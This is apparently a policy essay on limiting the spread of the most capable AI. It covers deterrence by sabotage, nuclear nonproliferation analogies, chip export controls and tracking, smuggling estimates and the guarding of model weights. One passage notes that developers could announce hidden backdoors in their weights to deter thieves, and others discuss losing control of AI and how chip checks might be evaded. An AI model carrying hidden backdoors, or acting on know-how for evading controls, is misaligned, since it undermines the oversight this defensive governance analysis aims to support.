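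One of CNN's sources said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. Biddle's article in The Intercept ten days later brought the story more attention but relied on CNN for the facts. Three Democratic senators asked for inspectors general to investigate this and another reported failure, in which an AI targeting system used outdated geographical data in an American strike on Minab, in Iran. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the senators' letter did not independently confirm either failure.

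The claim about a war is probably too strong. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and American warships followed it for weeks. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found no such chemicals. China was furious, but there was no fighting. Boarding a ship by force during a war would have been more dangerous, though it still might have led only to an angry protest.

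In the 2026 episode, AI produced false evidence of a nuclear danger, not of an AI project or an AI attack. The episode is still relevant to MAIM because the same agencies, increasingly with the same tools, would have to decide whether a rival had begun an intelligence recursion. Schuler reports that the American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for checking information that AI produces.

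A hostile group that wanted the United States and China to damage each other could also forge signs of a secret superintelligence project, or make an ordinary cyberattack on one look like the work of the other. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, warned in August 2026 that simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026).

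Human inspection eventually worked for the *Yinhe*, but a ship's cargo is much easier to check than an AI project. Inspectors could open the ship's containers, and the ship could wait while governments argued. Inspectors inside a data centre might still struggle to tell whether its AIs were designing their successors, and a government that feared a rapid recursion might not think it had weeks to find out.

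## Why keep the most capable AI from other states, and from which ones?

The threat of sabotage restrains only governments that have an AI project to lose, so it would not stop a terrorist group with a stolen model. It would also be much harder to manage among twenty governments than between two. These are the general reasons to limit how many actors have the most capable AI, but supporters of nonproliferation disagree about whom to exclude.

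### Three versions of nonproliferation

| Version | Who may have the most capable AI | Who may not |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude rogue actors | Almost every state | Terrorist groups and small pariah states |
| Allow responsible states | States that meet a standard of security and conduct | Rogue actors and all states that fall short |
| Allow leading powers only | The United States and China | Everyone else, including their allies |

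Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to keep the most capable AI from rogue actors. The four strategies they compare don't include a shared monopoly for the United States and China. When the paper came out, Hendrycks said that denying chips to powerful states was worth considering but wasn't the paper's focus. He also thought developers should first protect model weights from terrorists and disloyal employees, because protecting them from a superpower would be extremely difficult and probably matters less.

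Rival governments would give up little by helping to keep the most capable AI from rogue actors. Hendrycks compares AI chips to nuclear material, arguing that the United States is safer if Russia knows where all of Russia's nuclear material is. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese experts explore whether their governments could coordinate against misuse of AI by such groups. The experts belong to a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

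A policy of allowing only responsible states to have the most capable AI requires someone to decide which states are responsible, and to stick to that decision when it is inconvenient. The nuclear record is discouraging. Waltz (1981) recalls in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that President Carter approved a shipment of nuclear fuel to India in 1980, although India had tested a nuclear device and refused inspections of some of its facilities. Carter wanted good relations with countries that could help check the Soviet Union.

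The case for reserving the most capable AI for the leading powers needs stronger premises. Its supporters must think that states like France and Japan would add serious danger, even though they are stable and other states can deter them. They must also think that the United States and China can safely hold AI that nobody else can, and that both would withhold it from their own allies for as long as the danger lasts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI don't need to assume that the United States and China can hold such AI safely, because their proposed agreement, led by those two countries, would halt dangerous AI development there too. Everyone could keep using today's safe applications.

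### Why fewer holders might be safer

Some abilities help attackers more than defenders. An AI that finds software flaws can help either side, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that operators of critical infrastructure may leave known flaws in place for years, because the equipment has to keep running or the software's maker has gone out of business. Biology can be worse for defenders, since a disease spreads by itself while a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. Other abilities favor attackers less. A phone maker can fix a flaw on millions of devices within days, and a company with the best AI can look for flaws before criminals do. The case for withholding particular abilities is therefore stronger than the case for withholding all advanced AI.

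It is uncertain how much AI would help terrorists. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had plenty of money and several trained scientists, yet the attack killed 13 people. The cult had also tried to make biological weapons and failed, largely through technical mistakes. An AI might give similar groups the technical advice to avoid such mistakes, though some take the subway attack's low death toll as a sign that mass killing is too difficult for a helpful AI to make much difference.

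A second reason for caution is that a government can release a closed model's weights later, but nobody can recall them once they are public. The Centre for Future Generations' February 2026 report *Beyond the binary* warns that releasing weights can make misuse easier, and recommends that developers release models in stages as they demonstrate that each is safe. Open weights also make misuse harder to detect. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* notes that when a group runs a capable model on its own computers, no company can watch for suspicious requests or enforce the model's safeguards.

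Deterrence is also weaker against terrorist groups. They have little to lose, and they may escape blame because investigators can't always trace a cyberattack or a disease outbreak. This reasoning doesn't apply as well to pariah states. North Korea's leaders have a country to lose, and the United States and South Korea have deterred them from another full-scale invasion since 1953. The better reason to exclude North Korea is that it often steals and hacks on a scale too small to bring serious retaliation.

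Finally, fewer projects are easier to watch. Two holders have only each other to monitor, but twenty form 190 pairs of rivals. If analysts were wrong 10% of the time, as in the earlier example of the American laboratories, each government would wrongly suspect about two of its 19 rivals.

### How much does the number matter?

Suppose each holder has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, whatever the others do. With n holders, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 1 − 0.995^(10n).

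| Number of holders | Chance of a catastrophe in ten years |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 20 | 63% |

The 0.5% figure is invented, but any small risk that looks tolerable for one holder becomes very large when many holders run it for years.

The number of actors in the formula includes anyone who could cause a catastrophe, whether a country or a laboratory. If each of the dozen American laboratories in Arnold's count carried the 0.5% annual risk, the United States would face a 45% chance of a catastrophe over ten years. Making those laboratories more careful would then reduce the risk more than keeping the most capable AI from France.

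Some holders are also more dangerous than others. If two powers each carry a 0.5% yearly risk, the combined ten-year risk is 9.5%. Adding 18 careful states at 0.1% a year each raises it to 24%, while instead adding only one reckless group at 5% a year raises it to 46%. On these numbers, keeping out the one group reduces the risk more than keeping out all 18 states, which favours the policy that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

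The leading powers may not be the careful ones, since they build the most capable systems and may do so in a hurry. If each had a 2% yearly risk, they alone would create a 33% risk over ten years, and the 18 careful states would raise it only to 44%.

If the holders' risks are not independent, the total could be lower or higher. If all twenty holders ran copies of one model, they would share its flaws and might fail together or not at all. In the extreme case, the ten-year risk would be about 5%, the same as for a single holder. But twenty rivals might also cut corners to keep up with one another. If this doubled each holder's yearly risk to 1%, the ten-year risk would rise to 87%.

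More holders could also make each one more cautious, because each would have more rivals to fear. For twenty holders to be as safe as two, this caution would have to cut each holder's yearly risk from 0.5% to 0.05%. People have long argued about whether the spread of nuclear weapons has an effect like this.

### Would more holders restrain one another?

Waltz argued in 1981 that a gradual spread of nuclear weapons would be better than no spread or a rapid one. Before 1945, leaders often went to war because they misjudged their chances or thought they could survive defeat. Nuclear weapons make such mistakes harder to make, because anyone can see what a few warheads would do to a few cities. "Why fight if you can't win much and might lose everything?" he asked. He thought this applied to small and new nuclear states as much as to the superpowers.

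He could consistently welcome more nuclear states and prefer a world of only two great powers, because he didn't expect the bomb to turn a small country into a great power. A great power also needs a large economy and armed forces of every kind, and several small arsenals don't add up to a large one.

The record since then gives Waltz some support. He counted seven nuclear states, including Israel, and there are now nine. Nuclear states have held the weapons for roughly 500 state-years without using them in war since 1945. If each state had run a 0.5% risk per year of starting a nuclear war, the chance of getting this far without one would have been only about 8%. The true risk was therefore probably lower, though luck could also explain the record.

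The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan gave the best-known reply in "More Will Be Worse", his half of the book he wrote with Waltz, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. He argued that stable deterrence has three requirements. A state that already has the bomb must not attack a rival that is still building one. Both must have forces that can survive an attack, and both must prevent accidents and unauthorised use of their weapons. Waltz expected states to meet these requirements because it was in their interest. Sagan replied that states act through large organisations, which follow routines, protect their budgets and often learn only after something goes wrong.

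His evidence comes mainly from the United States, which he chose as a hard test because its civilian leaders had firm control of its armed forces. Even there, senior officers still favoured preventive war against the Soviet Union after President Truman had ruled it out. In 1953 General Nathan Twining warned the other chiefs that letting the Soviet Union build a large arsenal was a "suicidal path". The Air Force planned to respond to a crisis by sending its bombers to overseas bases that a surprise attack could have destroyed. It changed the plan only after civilian analysts at RAND went over the heads of the officers who resisted. The Navy's leaders didn't want to pay for missile submarines, which became the safest part of the American arsenal.

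Sagan expected civilians to have less control in some new nuclear states, and pointed to Pakistan, where the army had governed for more than half of the country's history. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and fought a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir a year later. Sagan examined the consequences of the tests in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*. Optimists point out that the war stayed small, while pessimists reply that two nuclear states still fought one, and that Pakistan may have felt safer sending troops across the Line of Control because it had the bomb.

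The Arms Control Wonk post *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) notes that Waltz, who thought the spread of nuclear weapons could help keep the peace, has to be right every time, while Sagan, who thought it made nuclear war more likely, has to be right only once. This doesn't settle the debate, because trying to keep countries from getting the bomb can also lead to war, as the attacks on Iraq and Iran showed.

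Waltz's argument applies only partly to AI. It depends on a weapon whose effects everyone can foresee and on owners that have cities to lose. It also depends on the weapon spreading slowly, so that new owners have time to adjust. Nuclear weapons may have spread slowly partly because of the nonproliferation policies that Waltz thought excessive. Superintelligence could also turn a smaller state into a great power, which Waltz thought nuclear weapons could not do, though the state would still need a lot of compute.

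The larger problem is that fear of retaliation can prevent deliberate attacks but not accidents. Suppose that half of each holder's 0.5% yearly risk comes from deliberate attacks and half from losing control of an AI. Even if twenty holders deterred each other's attacks perfectly, the ten-year risk from accidents would be 39%, about four times the total risk from two holders who weren't deterred at all. Rivals might also push each other to be more careful about accidents, for example by demanding inspections, but the threat of retaliation alone wouldn't do that. Sagan's view of how organisations behave is the better guide to the risk of losing control.

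### Is delay the most that nonproliferation can achieve?

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts that terrorists could use advanced AI to do terrible damage. But in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that a policy of keeping it from them will fail if it has to last more than a couple of years.

Her argument depends on two opposite trends in cost. Building the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, so a government that wants to limit the most capable AI has only a few large projects to worry about. But once a model reaches a given level of ability, matching it gets cheaper very quickly. Terrorists need only a model good enough to help them make a pathogen or attack a power grid, and more people can afford one each year.

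Toner compares this to a world in which building a bomb took less and less uranium. At first, governments could guard a few large stocks. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive as they became less effective. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* similarly argues that actual nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that governments could enforce it only because weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to make.

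Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous ability first costs $1 billion to build and that the cost falls by two-thirds each year. It will cost $1 million after a little over six years. If controls make everything ten times as expensive for a terrorist group, the group will reach the $1 million cost about two years later. If the cost falls by 90% each year, the same controls delay the group by only one year. As long as costs keep falling, even strict controls can only delay the spread.

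Toner calls the time between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She wants governments to use it to prepare. They could help power and water companies improve their computer security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and fund vaccines that work against many viruses. She supports some controls, such as keeping the newest models private for months or years, because they lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts also help by letting preparations start sooner. She thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had begun by 2025.

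Others doubt that the nuclear model suits AI. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that the model inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. *You Can't Export Control the Future*, from ICLE, a law and economics policy group, predicts that AI security will come to resemble fraud prevention, with constant monitoring and repair, more than arms control.

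Hendrycks and colleagues say in their paper that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution, so Toner overstates the disagreement in thinking that they want to prevent the spread of dangerous AI permanently. Both sides want delay, and they differ mainly in emphasis. The paper mostly discusses controls, while Toner focuses on what governments should do before the controls stop working. Her emphasis seems right if the delay is short, because a government that spent two years enforcing controls and neglected its defences would be no safer at the end.

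Toner admits her approach may also fail. If AI advances very fast, several new threats could arrive together, with too little time to prepare for any of them. A new technique could turn models that are already public into much better hackers, which would leave no buffer. She doesn't apply the argument to loss of control, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of living with machines more capable than themselves.

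Almost every government would agree to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, but this gets harder each year because terrorists need only a fixed level of AI capability, which becomes easier to reach. Limiting who can build the most advanced systems is more practical, since training one currently takes hundreds of thousands of chips. Toner thinks export controls are useless for stopping someone from running eight chips in a basement but much more realistic for limiting who can train these systems. Yet these limits would mostly hold back states like France and Japan, and the fear of terrorism gives little reason to exclude them. The case for excluding them has to rest on the dangers of losing control of AI and of a race with more competitors.

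## Can AI chips be kept from excluded states and groups?

A government that wants to limit who can build the most advanced AI can control chips more easily than researchers, who can move abroad, or their methods, which spread through published papers. Chips are physical objects that cost around $30,000 each, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. American export law covers even the chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because they depend on American designs and tools.

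Controlling chips is worthwhile only if compute largely determines how good an AI is. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to create a model and its performance on standard tests. Because the models in such comparisons differ enormously in size, the correlation is good evidence that a group with a thousandth of the leader's compute will fall far behind, but much weaker evidence that a country with a third of it will.

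### How similar are chips and enriched uranium?

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". Countries that export nuclear material already coordinate their rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group and measure shipments before and after each journey. The United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed, through the Nunn–Lugar programme. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that a shared fear of terrorists would likewise lead China to guard its chips.

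The comparison between AI chips and enriched uranium works well for production, because making either requires rare skills and expensive equipment, so governments know who the suppliers are. It works less well once the goods have left the factory.

Finding highly enriched uranium in an unexpected place is alarming because it has few civilian uses, whereas AI chips have many. Oracle (2025), an American cloud-computing company, objected to chip controls, pointing out that the same chips help banks catch fraud and shops recommend products. Oracle wanted to sell more computing, but it was right that most uses of these chips don't threaten anyone.

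Inspectors also know roughly how much uranium is dangerous. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as the amount from which a country might make a bomb. Nobody can name an equivalent number of chips, and any such number would fall as training methods improved.

Unlike a bomb-maker, who needs the uranium itself, an AI developer can rent chips over the internet from an owner on another continent. A chip can therefore stay where its export licence requires and still be used to train a model for a company that could not legally buy it.

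Finally, uranium-235 lasts for hundreds of millions of years, while AI chips become outdated within a few years. This partly helps the controls. Suppose leading projects double their compute every year, and an excluded country smuggles in half as much as one of them has. If the country got no more chips, it would have only a sixteenth as much as that project three years later. But leading projects would also keep discarding older chips, and those might be enough for a terrorist group.

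### What could each control show?

Hendrycks and colleagues propose several controls that would work together, because each leaves gaps.

| Control | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Licences and a chip register | Who bought each chip and where it should be | Whether it is still there |
| Inspections and cameras | Whether the declared chips are on site | Who is using them over the internet |
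| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Who is using it, or for what |
| Periodic authorisation | Whether a chip has passed its latest checks | Anything about a chip whose lock someone has broken |
| Limits on networking | Whether a chip is connected only to approved chips | What those chips are computing |
| Verified disposal | Whether a retired chip is really out of use | What happened to chips that nobody declared |

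The register would come first. Sellers would apply for a licence listing the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Companies with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors could then compare the register with what they found in data centres.

Inspectors wouldn't need to check every chip. If a data centre had secretly sold 1% of its chips, an inspector who checked 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Cameras that reveal tampering could watch the site between visits. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites could easily find undeclared data centres. That is plausible for very large ones, but a few hundred smuggled chips would fit in an ordinary building.

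A location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce, and the computer measures the delay. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 600 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away than it is, but couldn't make it seem closer without copying the chip's secret key to another device.

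Hendrycks and colleagues expect the method to be accurate to within tens to hundreds of kilometres. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from China, about 2,000 kilometres away, but often not from Malaysia, across a strait about a kilometre wide.

The chip industry has cast doubt on such checks. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements in a proposed American law "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the law, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests to confirm it.

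Periodic authorisation would go further by disabling smuggled chips, much as Apple can disable a stolen iPhone. A chip would need a new digital signature every so often to keep working. If each signature lasted 90 days, a smuggler's customer would get at most 90 days of use. However, whoever had the chip could spend years trying to bypass this check, and honest buyers might not want a foreign government to be able to turn off their data centres.

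Limits on networking are meant to restrict training. A chip that could connect only to approved partners could still run a finished model for customers, but nobody could add it to a large training cluster. These limits would do much less to stop an intelligence recursion, which relies largely on copies of a finished model.

Hendrycks and colleagues want fewer working chips to reach smugglers' customers, but they don't expect these measures to provide perfect security. They treat the technical features as an addition to export controls.

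### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, is the closest any government has come to rationing AI chips among other countries. The Biden administration published it on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. Until then, American officials had negotiated country by country, which was slow. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) describes months of talks over the Emirati technology company G42. To get Nvidia chips, G42 had to divest from Chinese firms, remove its Huawei equipment and partner with Microsoft.

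The rule replaced such deals with three tiers of countries.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland | About 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips per country from 2025 to 2027 |
| 3 | China and other countries under an American arms embargo | Almost none |

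A tier 2 country could double its cap by adopting similar export controls, but it had no way to reach tier 1 (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, *Silent Saboteurs*, 2025).

Tier 2 countries could host more chips than their national caps allowed, because American cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft could apply to build there without using up the caps. These companies had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States, and could put no more than a quarter of it outside tier 1 and no more than 7% in any one tier 2 country. A company with a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 of them in Switzerland, more than Switzerland's own cap. Companies from tier 2 countries could apply for separate quotas, which started at roughly 40,000 H100s per country and rose to 320,000 in 2027. The rule did more to keep chips under the control of companies the US government trusted than to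 limit how many a country could host.

In practice, this was the version of nonproliferation that allows responsible states to have the most capable AI, and the United States alone decided which states were responsible. The rule put many friendly countries in tier 2, including nearly two dozen members of NATO, and split the European Union's single market between tiers.

The main practical objection was that tier 2 countries would buy from China instead. Nvidia and Oracle, which stood to lose sales, lobbied hard against the rule, and Oracle called it "by far history's worst government technology idea". The worry about China was still reasonable, and Biden's officials had discussed it at length. They concluded that China couldn't yet supply its own companies with enough chips, so it would have few to export.

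Some AI developers also supported the rule. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), Anthropic called the rule essential for curbing smuggling and urged the Trump administration to keep and strengthen it. Anthropic buys computing power and competes with Chinese developers, so the rule also suited its business.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply. The Associated Press' *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025) reported that the administration was responding to complaints from industry and other countries. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had told senators that the rule sent a message to 120 nations that they couldn't count on the United States for AI. The European Commission welcomed the withdrawal and said that EU countries were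 an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

The government never enforced the rule, so nobody knows whether rationing would have worked. That the rule lasted only a short time shows how hard it is to exclude friendly countries, even for the country with the most power over the supply and even with generous exceptions.

### Looser and tighter controls since then

American policy has since moved in both directions. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, made the change official in January 2026. It now decides licence applications for such chips case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them. According to another law firm, Baker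 McKenzie, exporters must have the chips tested in the United States, guard against misuse by remote users, and certify that American customers have enough supply.

The H200 has about the same rated processing power as the H100, with more memory. The Diffusion Rule would have capped chips of this class for Switzerland, but a year later companies in China could apply to buy them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed his staff to approve these sales faster, citing three people with knowledge of the matter.

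Withdrawing the Diffusion Rule also accidentally created an opening. Since 2023, BIS had required licences for advanced chips sold to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. But when it announced that it wouldn't enforce the new rule, it left unclear whether a Chinese company's branch in a country such as Malaysia still needed one. BIS confirmed only on 31 May 2026 that it did. Nobody has established how many chips such companies bought in the meantime, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, and the guidance didn't require data centres to stop using them.

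Chinese companies could also rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. In November 2026, as Trump was preparing to meet Xi Jinping in Asia, the Bureau of Industry and Security acted against this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It covers ordinary AI chips, although it follows an executive order in calling AI "Super Intelligence" throughout.

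The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide significant compute to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. An exception allows Chinese companies to rent chips for recommending products or social media posts.

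Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of a chip's calculating power. The Diffusion Rule counted 50,000 H100s as 790 million units, so the new threshold equals about 760 H100s, a tiny fraction of what a leading developer uses for training.

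Data centres count together towards the threshold if they are networked to work as one. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres. It would struggle to train one large model that way, but it could run many copies of a finished model. The rule also depends on data centres finding out who ultimately owns their customers, which is difficult if a customer uses a front company.

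BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies operating there don't need a licence if the seller reports the transaction. These five are the only third states the rule adds beyond those on the older embargo and licence lists, far fewer than in the Diffusion Rule's second tier. The choice of countries shows that American controls are now mainly about China and much less about limiting AI in third states for its own sake.

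### Is there a law on chip location?

As of early December 2026, no American law requires chips to report their location, but Congress is close to passing one. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which was the last approval they needed to be included. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century.

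For at least 18 months, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to detect whether they have been diverted.

That last requirement may be weak. As drafted, the act could let companies meet it with inspections, signals from the chip or their own statements about where their chips are. The last option would leave the government relying on the companies' word. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 also gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement.

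*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Laiba Rehman, 2026) points out that the inspections in that version are "periodic" and need not be a surprise, and compares them unfavourably with nuclear inspections. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the criticism is sound. A data centre that knew the date of an inspection could borrow chips to replace any that were missing, so checking 300 chips would prove very little.

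### How many chips do smugglers move?

No government or company publishes a count of smuggled chips. The best-known estimate comes from a 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to rely on press reports and other indirect evidence. The middle estimate is nearly three times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a tier 2 country over three years.

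Court cases give a firmer but much lower figure, because they include only smugglers who get caught. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a single network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips.

A much larger case is now under investigation. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, reportedly agreed deals worth $12 billion with Nvidia. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that some of the chips may have gone to China, but nobody has shown this publicly. If each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, the deals would cover about 300,000 chips. Even if only a tenth of them reached China, this one customer would have supplied 30,000.

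Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee under oath that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This was his first acknowledgement that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain.

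The admission shows that smuggling happens, but not how much. Huang's defence is also a good argument for a register, because if the seller can lose track of its chips after a few resales, a licence that covers only the first sale can't keep them from an excluded buyer. The committee wants to question the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on 17 December. It has authorised a subpoena in case he refuses, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

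### Cheaper training and Chinese chips

Even if no chips were smuggled, the costs that Toner describes would keep falling. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, 50,000 chips could do work that would have needed 400,000 two years earlier. A cap like the one in the Diffusion Rule would have to shrink every year to keep the same abilities out of reach.

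DeepSeek R1 shows how this can happen. Goujon and colleagues found that DeepSeek sold access to R1 for about 4% of what OpenAI charged for its comparable o1 model. Nebius, a cloud company outside China, offered R1 for only slightly more, so the low price came mainly from an efficient design rather than from selling at a loss.

But DeepSeek also admitted that its limited supply of chips was holding it back. Developers with more chips can adopt the same efficient methods and build more capable AI, so chip controls can keep an excluded country behind them for some time.

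China's own chip production is the other threat to the controls. Chinese factories can't buy ASML's best machines, which print the finest circuits, so SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older machines and prints each layer in several passes. This is slower and ruins more chips. According to reporting that Goujon and colleagues cite, the share of Huawei's Ascend AI processors that came off SMIC's line usable rose from 20% to 40% in the year to early 2025. Dutch and Japanese companies were still servicing the older machines, because their governments had refused an American request to stop them.

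Huawei also depended on memory chips from South Korea. The United States restricted these in December 2024, but the press had reported the plan six months earlier, which gave Huawei time to stockpile them.

Chinese output was still small by American standards at the end of 2025. Kessler told Congress in June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model in 2026. Even so, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations forecast that Huawei's total output in 2026 would provide only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's, because Nvidia sells better chips and far more of them. Huawei's actual output in 2026 may be quite different.

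Whether third states can get advanced AI chips without US approval depends on how many China can spare. In January 2025 the Carnegie Endowment found no sign that Huawei had built a data centre abroad with its own advanced AI chips, because Chinese demand was using up the supply. While that lasts, a country that the United States refuses to supply has nowhere else to buy advanced chips in bulk. If China begins to export them in large numbers, the United States will need China's agreement to ration AI chips among third states.

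## Can the models themselves be kept from spreading?

Chip controls can limit who trains a new model, but a finished model is only a file, and its abilities can spread in five ways. A thief can copy the weights, or the developer can publish them. A competitor can train its own model on the original's answers. Researchers can take what they know to another company or country. Customers can pay to use the model for purposes the developer did not intend.

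Supporters of nonproliferation propose a barrier for each route, and events in 2026 give some idea of how much delay these barriers can buy.

### Guarding the weights

The size of a model's file makes it harder to steal. The largest models from Moonshot, a Chinese developer, contain nearly 3 trillion learned numbers, or weights, which would take up about 3 terabytes at one byte each. If a data centre let only one megabyte per second out to the internet, copying the file would take about five weeks, and someone might notice. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing traffic for this reason. Such a limit doesn't stop an employee who can walk into the building, and developers also have to move the weights to run a model at several sites.

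Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend more ordinary precautions, such as giving only employees who need the weights access to them. They want governments to test companies' defences, tell companies how foreign hackers operate, and let them vet applicants more thoroughly than the law now allows. Developers could also announce that their weights contain hidden backdoors, so that a thief could never be sure a stolen model was safe to use. The announcement might work even if it were false, but it could also alarm customers.

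Employees are as much of a concern as hackers, because some people in the field believe that everyone should have access to powerful AI, or that AIs should be free. A model can leak easily. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on the internet forum 4chan.

### Why not guard them from superpowers?

Hendrycks and colleagues concentrate on terrorists and disloyal employees because they consider security against a superpower "implausible".

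They expect that closing every route for espionage could take years of extreme effort, during which American AI would become less competitive. The greatest loss would be people, because at most American AI companies, they write, a double-digit percentage of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a security clearance. If companies removed them all, many would go abroad, and the remaining staff would have to move to an isolated site. Rivals might also find such a secretive project more threatening, which would make sabotage more likely.

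The United States has made this mistake before. In 1950 it revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, because officials suspected he was a communist. He left for China in 1955 and led the development of its missiles.

Hendrycks and colleagues also think theft of a model's weights by a rival superpower would probably do less harm than publication, because published weights reach terrorists, who are far more likely than a superpower to make a biological weapon.

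The choice seems reasonable, but North Korea, one of the rogue actors the plan is meant to exclude, hacks far better than any terrorist group. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. Defences designed to stop terrorists might not keep North Korea out.

The 2024 RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* provides a more precise standard, with five levels of security. The third is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, the fourth to stop routine operations by leading cyber powers, and the fifth to stop those powers' top-priority operations. Hendrycks has said that the third or fourth level matters more than the fifth. The third is probably too low to keep out North Korea.

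Even the best-defended institutions lose secrets. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had obtained from the US National Security Agency. A month later North Korean hackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. If a superpower stole a model, it might leak again in the same way.

### Copied answers and departing researchers

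A competitor can copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the competitor sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This saves it much of the work of finding out what good answers look like.

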